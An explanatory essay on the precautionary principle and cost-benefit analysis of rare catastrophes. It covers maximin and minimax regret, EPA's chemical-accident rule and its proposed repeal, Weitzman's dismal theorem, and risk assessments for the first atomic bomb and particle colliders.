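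Minimax regret is a cautious rule that takes gains into account. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how far its outcome falls short of the best available outcome in that state. The rule picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. In the original gamble, adopting has a maximum regret of 10,000 and refusing has a maximum regret of 100, so the rule favours refusing. If success were worth +20,000, refusing would have the larger maximum regret and the rule would favour adopting.

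Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save, although the chemical would certainly harm animals that drink the water. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Treatment could result in both losses, a total of −17, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But leaving it alone could mean losing a lake that treatment would have saved, a regret of 7. Needless treatment causes a regret of 5, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson sides with maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

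Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes a compromise that he calls the α-precautionary principle. Officials choose the best and worst cases plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight, α, to give the worst one. Anyone who gives the disaster more than about 1 per cent of the weight would refuse the original gamble. If success were worth +10,000, they would refuse only if they gave the disaster more than 50 per cent of the weight.

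The weight works like a probability in this arithmetic, but it measures an official's pessimism instead of a fact about the technology. Farber sees this as an advantage, because politicians and the public can understand and debate the choice. It also means two officials with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

### Refusing is dangerous too

All these calculations give refusal a value of 0, as if nothing bad could come of it. Sunstein objects to the strong principle mainly because refusing carries its own risks. A rule against any action that might cause harm therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing.

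He describes three ways in which a precaution can cause harm:

- It can deprive people of benefits. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also delays good ones.
- It can lead people to use something else that is dangerous. EPA feared that stricter limits on arsenic in tap water would raise costs and push people towards private wells with more contamination.
- It can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

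The arsenic rule shows how much deaths caused by regulatory costs could matter. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives annually or more than 100. Estimates of the regulatory spending that leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million. At those rates, the rule would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year, so it could cause more deaths than it prevents or save dozens of lives on balance. Sunstein admits that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths, but the strong precautionary principle does not require proof of harm.

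Defenders of the principle call this objection a straw man. The economist Alan Randall points out that it assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and historical cases suggest that these risks are often far from equal. This is a good defence of the Rio Declaration but a weaker one of the Wingspread statement, which sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be.

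Maximin avoids paralysis because it compares all the options and picks the one whose worst case is least bad. But this can favour adopting a hazardous technology. If refusing to build a pesticide plant could lead to a famine worse than any accident at the plant, maximin would favour building it, even if the famine were extremely unlikely. The result depends on which worst cases people think to include.

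### The value of keeping options open

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, keeps three narrower forms of precaution: one for catastrophic risks, one for irreversible harm, and margins of safety for lesser dangers that still give special reason for concern.

Irreversible harm deserves separate treatment because people may learn more after it is too late to go back. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose, in the original gamble, that a year's study costing 10 in all would show for certain whether the technology would cause a disaster. With a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, adopting at once is worth 49.5. Waiting is worth 89.5 (0.995 × 100 − 10), because the technology goes ahead only if the study shows it is safe.

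Waiting is better than adopting immediately whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the level at which expected value would favour refusing outright. It is also better than refusing for good unless the disaster is more than 90 per cent likely. People can therefore have a strong reason to delay a technology without any special fear of the worst case. Strangely, someone following maximin would not even pay for the study, because paying could leave them with −10, while refusing at once guarantees 0.

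Real studies rarely settle the question, and the loss from delay may be far greater than 10. The White House's 2003 guidance to regulators suggested deferring some decisions until agencies had better data, but warned that delay can also do harm. In a pandemic, for example, many people could die while officials wait. Refusing a technology can also have irreversible effects, such as deaths from starvation that it could have prevented. The case for waiting is strongest when people can learn about the danger without exposing anyone to it, and before they have spent most of the money. Austria lost much of the benefit of waiting because it voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant after most of the money had been spent.

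### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that avoiding them may be worthwhile even by expected value.
- The probabilities may have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Sunstein has in mind cases where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
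- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Maximin adds little under the first two conditions, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already lead to the same choice. In the original gamble, a 5 per cent chance of disaster is enough to give refusing the higher expected value. If the disaster were worth −10 billion, a chance of one in a million would be enough, since the expected loss of 10,000 would be a hundred times the gain.

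Fat tails are harder to deal with. As Farber explains, extreme events are so rare that there is seldom enough data to show how likely they are, so a problem that looks like risk can turn into uncertainty. The economist Martin Weitzman used this difficulty to challenge cost-benefit analysis.

Maximin clearly does something that expected value cannot do only when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein warns against giving up very large gains. He compares worst cases with "miracles", technologies that offer a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit, which a follower of maximin would also reject.

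### Gardiner's conditions at a pesticide plant

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited form of maximin in 2006. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes his example of a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the bullet was extremely unlikely might choose the first option, but without any knowledge of the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk death for an extra $50.

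Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) used maximin to argue for principles of justice. Maximin applies when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and risk unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes invented catastrophes.

The plant at Bhopal met some of these conditions more clearly than others. Thousands of deaths are unacceptable by almost any standard. The threat was also realistic, at least after the company's inspection in 1982. The probabilities are more debatable. Nobody could have reliably calculated the chance that every safeguard would fail together, but the plant's earlier accidents showed that the chance of some large leak was not negligible.

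Whether there was little to gain depends on the decision. India needed pesticides to protect its food supply, so a decision about whether to make them at all would not meet this condition. Storing the MIC in one large tank instead of small drums helped farmers far less, and even less once the factory had stopped producing it. Gardiner's rule would therefore give a good reason to change how the plant stored the chemical, but a much weaker reason to ban the insecticide.

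People would also disagree about whose gains count. Rawls imagined a single chooser who might end up in anyone's position, but at Bhopal the farmers who gained and the plant's neighbours who faced the gas were different people. A neighbour could reasonably care little about a cheaper insecticide that mattered a great deal to a farmer. The philosopher Simon Caney similarly says that, with climate change, rich countries get nearly all the benefits of taking the risk and poor countries suffer most of the harm.

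Sunstein objects that these conditions make the rule nearly trivial. Anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but the precautions people argue about cost much more. Gardiner thinks climate change meets his conditions because the world economy could afford to cut emissions. Sunstein replies that the cuts maximin would require could raise energy prices enough to cause serious poverty and unemployment. His reply succeeds if maximin means eliminating every possible climate catastrophe at once, but not if it means a more gradual programme. Bhopal also suggests that a rule against taking terrible risks for small gains is worth having, because managers do not always follow it without being told.

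*There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single rule could capture what people mean by precaution. It argues that several distinct practices in navigation match people's judgments about when to be careful better than Gardiner's rule does, and that ranking these practices as weak or strong makes little sense.

### Ruin, modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the odds hardly matter for one kind of disaster, which they call ruin. Ruin is an irreversible loss, such as the extinction of humanity or of all life on Earth.

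Taleb and colleagues argue that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Someone who survives a small risk may think it reasonable to take it again, and the chance of ruin grows with repetition. If each gamble carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the overall chance is 63 per cent after 10,000 gambles and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

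They apply this reasoning only to harm that could spread through a whole system. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but they say its effects are local and that engineers have studied them extensively. They therefore accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, though not for enough to create a global danger. By the same reasoning, they would leave a pesticide plant to ordinary risk management, since even the gas at Bhopal stayed in and around one city.

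Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops until scientists are nearly certain that the crops are safe. They argue that the plants can breed with wild relatives and that nobody can recall them. In traditional breeding, by contrast, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads. Almost 90 per cent of American corn was genetically modified in 2014, so a hidden danger to health could affect nearly everyone.

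They argue that their principle would not cause paralysis, because it does not apply to most everyday risks. Someone who crosses a road risks one life, not all of humanity. They also reject the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say that bad policy causes hunger, and that the United States could feed hundreds of millions of people with the corn it turns into fuel.

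The repetition argument is correct for a society that keeps taking the same risk, but it does not show that a single small risk is as bad as certain ruin. It also assumes that the risk does not shrink quickly. If the chance of ruin started at 1 in 10,000 and halved with every new gamble, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000.

A deeper problem with the argument from infinite harm is that refusing modified crops might also carry some chance of ruin, perhaps because only an engineered plant could survive some future disease. Any such chance would make the expected loss infinite whether we adopted the crops or refused them, so we couldn't compare the two choices. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some dangers as practically impossible, since life has survived over three billion years of natural variation. But this is a judgment about probability, which their argument was supposed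 to make unnecessary. A supporter of modified crops could say that the chance of ruin from a maize plant is practically zero too.

Sunstein says nuclear power and modified crops now look "badly out of date" as examples of technologies that call for maximin. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially for about 30 years without a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues would answer that a good record does not rule out a hidden danger, and the statistics partly support them. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 30 years without a disaster rules out only a yearly chance of disaster above about 10 per cent.

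The better evidence is biological evidence on whether a modified crop has any credible way to cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues give this evidence too little weight. They say a geneticist is no more qualified to judge the danger than a carpenter is to judge the odds at roulette. Anyone can work out those odds from the design of the wheel, but whether an altered gene could spread worldwide and do fatal damage depends on how plants and ecosystems work, which probability theory cannot show.

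### When people know something about the odds

Some economists deny that the problem of unknown odds exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, since their choices show how likely they think it is. In the 2024 paper, Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. That does not mean the dogs know the real odds, and people can be just as ignorant.

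Following maximin when the odds are unknown does not require an infinite aversion to risk, as critics often claim. A person who refuses a gamble with a known one-in-a-million chance of disaster may well be too cautious, because the expected loss can be weighed against the expected gain. When nobody has any idea of the odds, that calculation can't be done, so it can't show that refusing is too cautious.

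Sunstein nevertheless thinks complete ignorance is rare. More often, officials face what he calls bounded uncertainty, in which they know a probability lies within some range but not where. Knowing the range may be enough to decide. In the 1957 reactor study, the highest estimate of the probability of a major release was one in 100,000 a year. With yearly payoffs like those in the original gamble, adopting would have had a positive expected value on every expert's estimate, though the experts' range could have been wrong.

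When the range is too wide to settle the decision, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a loss of $10 million. Under maximin, the government would ban the technology, but if it could easily afford the loss, it should probably allow it. Sunstein also warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on eliminating one of them, leaving nothing for less terrible dangers that are 90 per cent likely to happen.

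His conclusion is more sympathetic to precaution than his earlier attacks might suggest. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, nobody knows the odds, and waiting would be unwise. His examples include artificial intelligence. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it", though he gives no formula for deciding how many are too many.

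*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, supports the precautionary principle better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does. On this view, someone could refuse the original gamble even after learning that the chance of disaster was exactly 0.5 per cent, because they gave the loss of 10,000 more weight than an expected-value calculation would.

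Philosophers also disagree about whether precaution can be a consistent rule. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. Defenders replied that his proofs assumed people could compare all the probabilities and values involved, which is often impossible in the cases where the principle is meant to apply. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that a conflict remains even when many of those comparisons are missing.

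One of Stewart's proofs concerns a rule that rejects any option sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, when neither chance is negligible. This rule contradicts the idea that people may accept the more dangerous option for its other advantages in even one case. The contradiction is almost immediate, but it shows that supporters of such an absolute rule must hold that no benefit could ever justify a substantially higher chance of catastrophe. The proof may not apply to Gardiner's version if people use it only when they cannot tell which option is more dangerous.

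Stewart also considers applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. People would first keep every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then choose among those options using another rule, possibly a cautious one such as maximin.

If experts put the chance of disaster in the original gamble between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, only adopting would pass the first step. If they put it between 0.1 and 5 per cent, both options would pass, and maximin would then favour refusing. The worst case is the same in both situations, so the decision depends on the highest probability of disaster the experts are willing to call reasonable.

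## Can cost-benefit analysis deal with rare catastrophes?

Cost-benefit analysis can deal with a rare catastrophe when analysts can at least roughly estimate its likelihood and severity. Even without a probability, they can calculate how much danger a precaution must remove to justify its cost. The method fails when the most extreme outcomes account for most of the expected loss and nobody knows how extreme they could be.

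### The price of a small risk of death

Analysts start with the expected loss. An accident that would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $10 million a year, so a precaution that removes the danger is worth up to that amount.

To include deaths, officials use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $104 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10.4 million to prevent, on average, one death. EPA has used this value for chemical accidents.

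The $10.4 million value of a statistical life is based on small risks, mostly on the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. Nobody would agree to die for that amount, and it may be a poor guide to a disaster that kills a whole neighbourhood. Survivors of such a disaster can lose their families, their homes and everyone who might have helped them.

Analysts also discount the future, counting a later cost or benefit as smaller than the same amount today. American agencies have often used yearly rates of 3 and 7 per cent. A $39 billion disaster a century from now counts as $2 billion today at 3 per cent, but only $45 million at 7 per cent. The choice of rate matters little for a rule whose cost and reduction in danger are about the same every year, because the costs and benefits shrink together. It matters a great deal for effects on distant generations. At 3 per cent, one death today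 outweighs more than two million deaths 500 years from now.

### What EPA would save by repealing its own rule

EPA's 2024 rule on chemical accidents included the right to request information from plants, but most of its cost came from safer technology. Refineries and chemical manufacturers had to look for safer ways to run their existing processes. Those that had a recent accident, were within a mile of a similar plant, or used highly toxic hydrofluoric acid in a refinery unit also had to adopt at least one improvement.

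EPA (2024) expected the whole rule to cost $256.9 million a year at a 3 per cent discount rate, including $214 million for safer technology. Its figure of $296.9 million at 7 per cent looks like an arithmetic error, because the ten-year total in the same analysis works out at about $259 million a year and the 2026 proposal gives a lower figure for the item responsible.

EPA's 2026 proposal would repeal or weaken most of these duties, and plants would have to consider safer technology only for new processes. EPA estimates that the changes would save between $234.7 million and $241.9 million a year. Ending the duty to answer the public's requests accounts for $12.7 million of the savings, or roughly $1,100 per plant, so disclosure is a small part of the dispute over money.

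EPA's summary of the proposal puts no dollar value on accidents that the repealed duties might have prevented. It mentions benefits such as clearer rules and less duplication of workplace safety standards.

### What the accident record includes

From 2016 to 2020, the regulated plants reported 488 accidents, which caused about $540 million of damage a year. These figures come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023), a draft of the economic analysis for the 2024 rule. The average accident cost $5.5 million, but the median cost was only $50,000. The most expensive accident cost about $700 million, a quarter of the five-year total.

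About 84 per cent of the recorded cost was damage to the plants' own property. The accidents killed 18 people on plant grounds and nobody outside them, and the recorded off-site harm was $42 million a year. Companies already have a strong reason to protect their own property, so the usual argument for regulation, that companies ignore harm to others, applies to only a small part of the recorded damage.

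EPA had no data on how many accidents each part of the rule would prevent, so it used break-even analysis. At the average cost per accident, the rule would break even if it prevented about 47 of the roughly 100 accidents a year. Preventing that many would be remarkable for a rule whose costs fall mostly on refineries and chemical manufacturers, which are a minority of the regulated plants. EPA noted that the rule could also break even by preventing one very expensive accident each year.

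The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, welcomed EPA's use of this method in the proposed rule and its decision to describe the benefits mostly in words instead of putting a price on them.

### What the record leaves out

EPA stressed that the $540 million was only part of the harm. Its analysis gives some idea of the size of the missing costs.

| Cost left out | What is known about its size |
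|---|---|
| Lost production | $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion a year, if it is two to three times the damage to the plants' property |
| Lower home values | $39.5 billion around 661 plants whose accidents between 2004 and 2019 had effects outside the fence |
| Higher fuel prices | $2.4 billion for Californians after one refinery accident in 2015 |
| A very large explosion | About $2 billion for one in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, which killed 23 workers |

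Spread over 16 years, the loss in home values alone is about $2.5 billion a year. The rule could pay for itself by preventing a tenth of that loss. But these costs overlap, so simply adding them to the $540 million would overstate the total. Other companies may make up for lost production, and some of what drivers pay in higher prices becomes profit for other refineries. Home prices also partly reflect buyers' fear of future accidents, so counting the damage from those accidents as well would count some losses twice.

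The database also leaves out some accidents. A refinery in Philadelphia caught fire and exploded in 2019, releasing hydrofluoric acid, but its owner withdrew the process from the programme before the next report was due. According to *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), filed by the environmental law group Earthjustice with several other organisations, many neighbours had not known of the danger. In the refinery's own worst-case scenario, a toxic cloud would travel more than seven miles and could affect over a million people.

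Near misses are another gap in accident records. In 2018 an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, caused more than $550 million of damage. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), written by former EPA staff, points out that a tank of hydrofluoric acid stood 150 feet from the blast. Flying debris could have punctured it and sent a toxic cloud over the city. An accident record includes the property damage but nothing for the possible toxic release, although the chance of such a release is part of the expected loss from running the refinery.

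On the other hand, the years EPA chose may have been unusually expensive. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts 113 deaths and $6.74 billion of property damage at the regulated plants since 2004. The damage averages about $300 million a year, compared with $490 million a year in EPA's five-year period, though inflation may explain some of the difference.

In 2026 EPA defended the repeal by arguing that no specific data show that the duties it wants to remove would reduce accidents, and that accidents were already falling, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Environmental Protection Network correctly replied that these figures don't measure the 2024 rule's effect, because its main requirements were not yet in force. The decline still matters, because if only 81 accidents of average severity are left to prevent each year, the rule must prevent more than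 half of them to justify its $240 million cost.

EPA also argues that it can order plants with poor records to consider safer technology when it takes enforcement action against them. The former staff doubt this, since in 2020 EPA had about 35 qualified inspectors for more than 11,000 plants. Its goal was to inspect about 3 per cent of them a year, so inspecting them all would take more than 30 years. Enforcement after an accident also does little good if the plant's first serious accident is catastrophic.

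### One Bhopal in 160 years

EPA's $540 million figure includes no accident on the scale of Bhopal, the kind Congress had most in mind when it ordered these rules. Break-even analysis can show how much such an accident would change the result.

If an accident killed 3,000 people, and each death were valued at an illustrative $13 million, somewhat more than EPA used, the deaths alone would cost $39 billion. Dividing this by $240 million a year gives about 160 years, so the duties EPA wants to repeal would be worth keeping if they averted one such accident in that time. At EPA's own value of $10.4 million per death, they would have to avert one every 130 years.

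An accident this size would also injure many people, and the duties might prevent some ordinary accidents. If the duties cut the recorded damage by a quarter, or $135 million a year, preventing one such disaster in about 370 years would cover the rest of the cost.

But a rule can prevent only accidents that would otherwise have happened. For each disaster rate, the table shows what share of the danger the duties would have to remove to break even, counting only deaths from disasters, and the probability that the country would have gone 40 years without a disaster.

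| Chance of a disaster somewhere in the country each year | Share the duties must prevent | Chance of 40 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 12% | 13% |
| 1 in 50 | 31% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 62% | 67% |
| 1 in 500 | More than 100%, so impossible | 92% |

No accident at an American chemical plant has killed thousands of nearby residents in the four decades since Bhopal. This makes the first row rather unlikely, but it hardly helps to choose among the others, and whether the rule is worthwhile depends on that choice. EPA started from almost the same costs in 2024 and 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

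Break-even analysis at least makes the disagreement more precise. Someone who supports the repeal on economic grounds should believe that the duties would prevent fewer disasters than needed to break even, and that preventing ordinary accidents would not make up the difference. Engineers can examine those beliefs plant by plant, which is more useful than arguing about whether a disaster is "possible".

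### Should one large accident count for more than many small ones?

Expected loss treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators disagree and limit how often an accident may kill a given number of people.

Hong Kong limits how likely a fatal accident at a hazardous installation may be, and the limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. The Netherlands has used a guideline that falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. Dutch officials could depart from the guideline if they gave reasons.

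| Deaths in one accident | Hong Kong: highest yearly chance | Netherlands: highest yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

In Hong Kong, multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.001 expected deaths a year both for ten deaths at 1 in 10,000 and for 1,000 deaths at 1 in 1 million, so each death has the same weight at these points. On the Dutch scale, the same calculation gives 0.0001 for ten deaths and 0.000001 for 1,000, so the Dutch guideline treats a death in the larger accident as 100 times as serious.

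People who favour the steeper limit argue that, besides killing people, a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and make people lose trust in the authorities. Opponents reply that deaths in small accidents matter just as much, and that money spent on preventing one death in a huge accident might have saved several people elsewhere. These wider harms justify giving very large accidents some extra weight, but it is hard to see how they could justify a factor of 100 in every case.

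Hong Kong's guidelines also have a cut-off at 1,000 deaths. They treat an accident that could kill more people as unacceptable unless its yearly chance is below one in a billion. This is close to maximin for the largest accidents, since almost no benefit or safeguard could make a plant that might cause one acceptable.

All these limits apply to one installation at a time. If each of the 11,500 or so American plants under EPA's programme had a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, the country could expect such a disaster about once every 87 years. Nobody can confirm that a plant meets a limit of one in a billion by watching it, so regulators have to trust the same kind of calculation used in Rasmussen's study of nuclear reactors, which overstated confidence in its results.

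### Weitzman's dismal theorem

At Hong Kong's rate of decline, each tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount to the expected toll. The total stays finite because a plant can't kill more people than live within reach of it. Martin Weitzman asked what happens when the loss has no such limit, which he feared might be true of climate change.

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a loss of 1 unit, and smaller and smaller chances of losing 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The expected loss depends on how quickly the chances fall as the losses grow.

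| When the loss grows tenfold, its chance falls to | Expected loss if no loss can exceed 1 million | Expected loss if no loss can exceed 1 trillion | Expected loss with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| One-tenth | 0.07 | 0.13 | No finite value |
| One-fifth | 1.27 | 81.9 | No finite value |

Analysts can safely ignore the largest losses in the first row. In the last row, the largest losses outweigh everything else combined, and raising the limit from a million to a trillion makes the answer more than 60 times as large.

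Weitzman's 2009 theorem shows that something similar can happen even though nobody can lose more than everything they have. It rests on three assumptions:

- Extra consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. In the standard formula, an extra unit is worth C to the power of −η, where C is what people already consume and η is a positive number.
- Each further degree of warming cuts consumption by a similar proportion, so extreme warming could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.
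- Scientists have limited data and don't know how widely the possible amounts of warming are spread. This makes extreme warming more likely than it would be under a bell curve of known width.

On these assumptions, the value of extra consumption grows exponentially with warming, while the probability of extreme warming falls much more slowly. Their product grows without limit, so the expected value is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the future. If scientists knew the width of the bell curve, its probabilities would fall fast enough to keep the expected value finite.

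Weitzman did not want governments to spend everything they had on preventing climate change. He accepted that an analyst could get a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, for instance by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. But he objected that the answer would depend largely on that limit, and that nobody has a good way to choose it. Readers of a cost-benefit study of climate change that reports one precise figure may therefore not see its most important assumption.

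William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Probabilities must fall slowly enough as outcomes become more extreme, and people must be willing to pay without limit to avoid coming close to zero consumption. He doubted the second condition because societies accept tiny chances of terrible events and don't spend nearly all their income on preventing an asteroid impact.

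He also argued that governments can learn and change course. If warming turned out much faster than expected, they could cut emissions more sharply before the worst happened. In his own model, high climate sensitivity led to catastrophe only when combined with very severe economic damage and a failure to act.

Nordhaus argues persuasively that the infinite expected loss comes from how the mathematics treats near-zero consumption, a condition nobody has observed. His argument that we could learn of a catastrophe in time to prevent it is weaker, because warming lags behind emissions and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. It would fail completely for a disaster that happened all at once. Neither argument refutes Weitzman's practical point that even a finite answer can depend mainly on a guess about the worst case.

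### Posner's price for extinction

The American judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of applying economics to law, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments should use cost-benefit analysis even for the risk of human extinction. He thought people neglect such risks because the probabilities seem small and nothing similar has happened before. Rough figures would at least show whether the neglect was reasonable.

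Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, an estimate he considered conservative. At that figure, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year has an expected cost of $60 million a year. This is small for a government but could exceed the net benefit of a single physics experiment. He wanted an official body to review dangerous research before it went ahead.

He also ran the calculation in reverse. If a government refuses to spend more than $6 million a year to remove a danger that could cost $600 trillion, it is acting as if the yearly chance of that loss were no more than 1 in 100 million. Officials who think the chance is higher should spend more or explain why they don't. Like break-even analysis, this turns a vague sense that a danger is remote into a number that someone can challenge.

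The weak point of Posner's method is the price it puts on extinction. Eight billion deaths at $13 million each would cost $104 quadrillion, about 170 times his figure, and neither sum includes people who would never be born. There is no market in which to observe how much extra pay humanity would demand for risking extinction, and nobody could collect that pay afterward. The method is most useful when a precaution would be worthwhile even at Posner's low price.

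### Could the first atomic bomb have set fire to the air?

Physicists faced such a decision before anyone had written about the economics of extinction. While designing the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos, some of them worried that its heat could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They could not test this safely, so they relied on theory.

Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Emil Konopinski and two colleagues concluded that nitrogen in the air could not keep a nuclear reaction going. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work. They gave no figure for the risk.

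A figure appeared only in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition was impossible. He told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

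Bethe was probably right about the physics, but Compton never disputed Buck's account, so he may well have considered a three-in-a-million risk of ending humanity acceptable. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* multiplies that probability by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion and gets roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton weighed the risk against a Nazi victory, though he told Buck that even Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945. The public knew nothing about the question, so only a small group of scientists and officials could have weighed the danger.

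### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, could destroy the planet. The most serious scenario involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn everything they touched into the same kind of matter. This could happen only if several unlikely things were all true, including that strangelets could be stable, carry a negative charge and form in the collider.

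The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to examine the danger. They thought that theory alone ruled it out, but they also looked for evidence in nature. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions somewhat like those in the collider. From this the committee calculated upper limits on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years. In the revised version of its report, the limits ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the committee's assumptions.

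A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. It put the upper limit on the probability of a quick catastrophe at 2 in 100 million over ten years, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". It also said that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were 2 in 100 million in each of those 50 million ten-year periods, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 per cent. The limit was consistent with near-certain safety over ten years, but it could not support the claim about 500 million years.

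### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but objected to the claim that these limits were reassuring on their own. He thought anyone relying on a limit should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit.

He multiplied the CERN group's limit by the world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The least favourable limit in the Brookhaven committee's revised report gave 60,000. He argued that the government would never have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Because people are normally averse to risk, he reasoned, a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. So a risk as high as the limit would be unacceptable, even after counting the scientific benefits.

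The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A 2 in 100 million chance of death is tiny for one person, about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, but the collider would have imposed it on six billion people at once, for an expected 120 deaths. The second step of Kent's argument is more open to question, because governments often accept a small risk of many deaths where they would refuse to kill identified people. But the argument doesn't depend on the victims being identified, and officials do reject projects that they expect to kill 120 unknown members of the public for a modest benefit.

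Kent also asked what limit would be consistent with other safety rules. The target in British guidance on nuclear waste was to keep the chance of serious harm to a small group, perhaps five people, below one in a million a year. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low for a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, its yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 trillion, or 10⁻¹⁵.

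Including future generations makes the limit even stricter. If the population stayed at ten billion for the next billion years and each person lived for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Kent's limit then falls to 10⁻²² a year. He did not discount these lives, and he pointed out that the British guidance gave future people at least as much protection as people alive now.

These limits are much less convincing than the 120 deaths. Nuclear waste rules are unusually strict, and other activities that governments permit would imply a looser standard. Nobody can demonstrate that a risk is as low as 10⁻¹⁵, because a mistake in the theory or the calculation is far more likely than that. And if probabilities this small count against an experiment, equally small chances that it leads to a discovery that saves humanity must count in its favour. Kent acknowledged this last problem, but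 replied that supporters of the experiment would then have to argue that the benefits justified the risk, instead of calling it negligible.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN proposed comparing the collider's risk with the risk from asteroids, and treating a smaller artificial risk as acceptable. Kent estimated that the chance of an asteroid ending humanity in a given year was between one in a billion and one in 100 million. Kent thought the comparison was no better than a factory excusing the deaths it causes because far more people die of natural causes.

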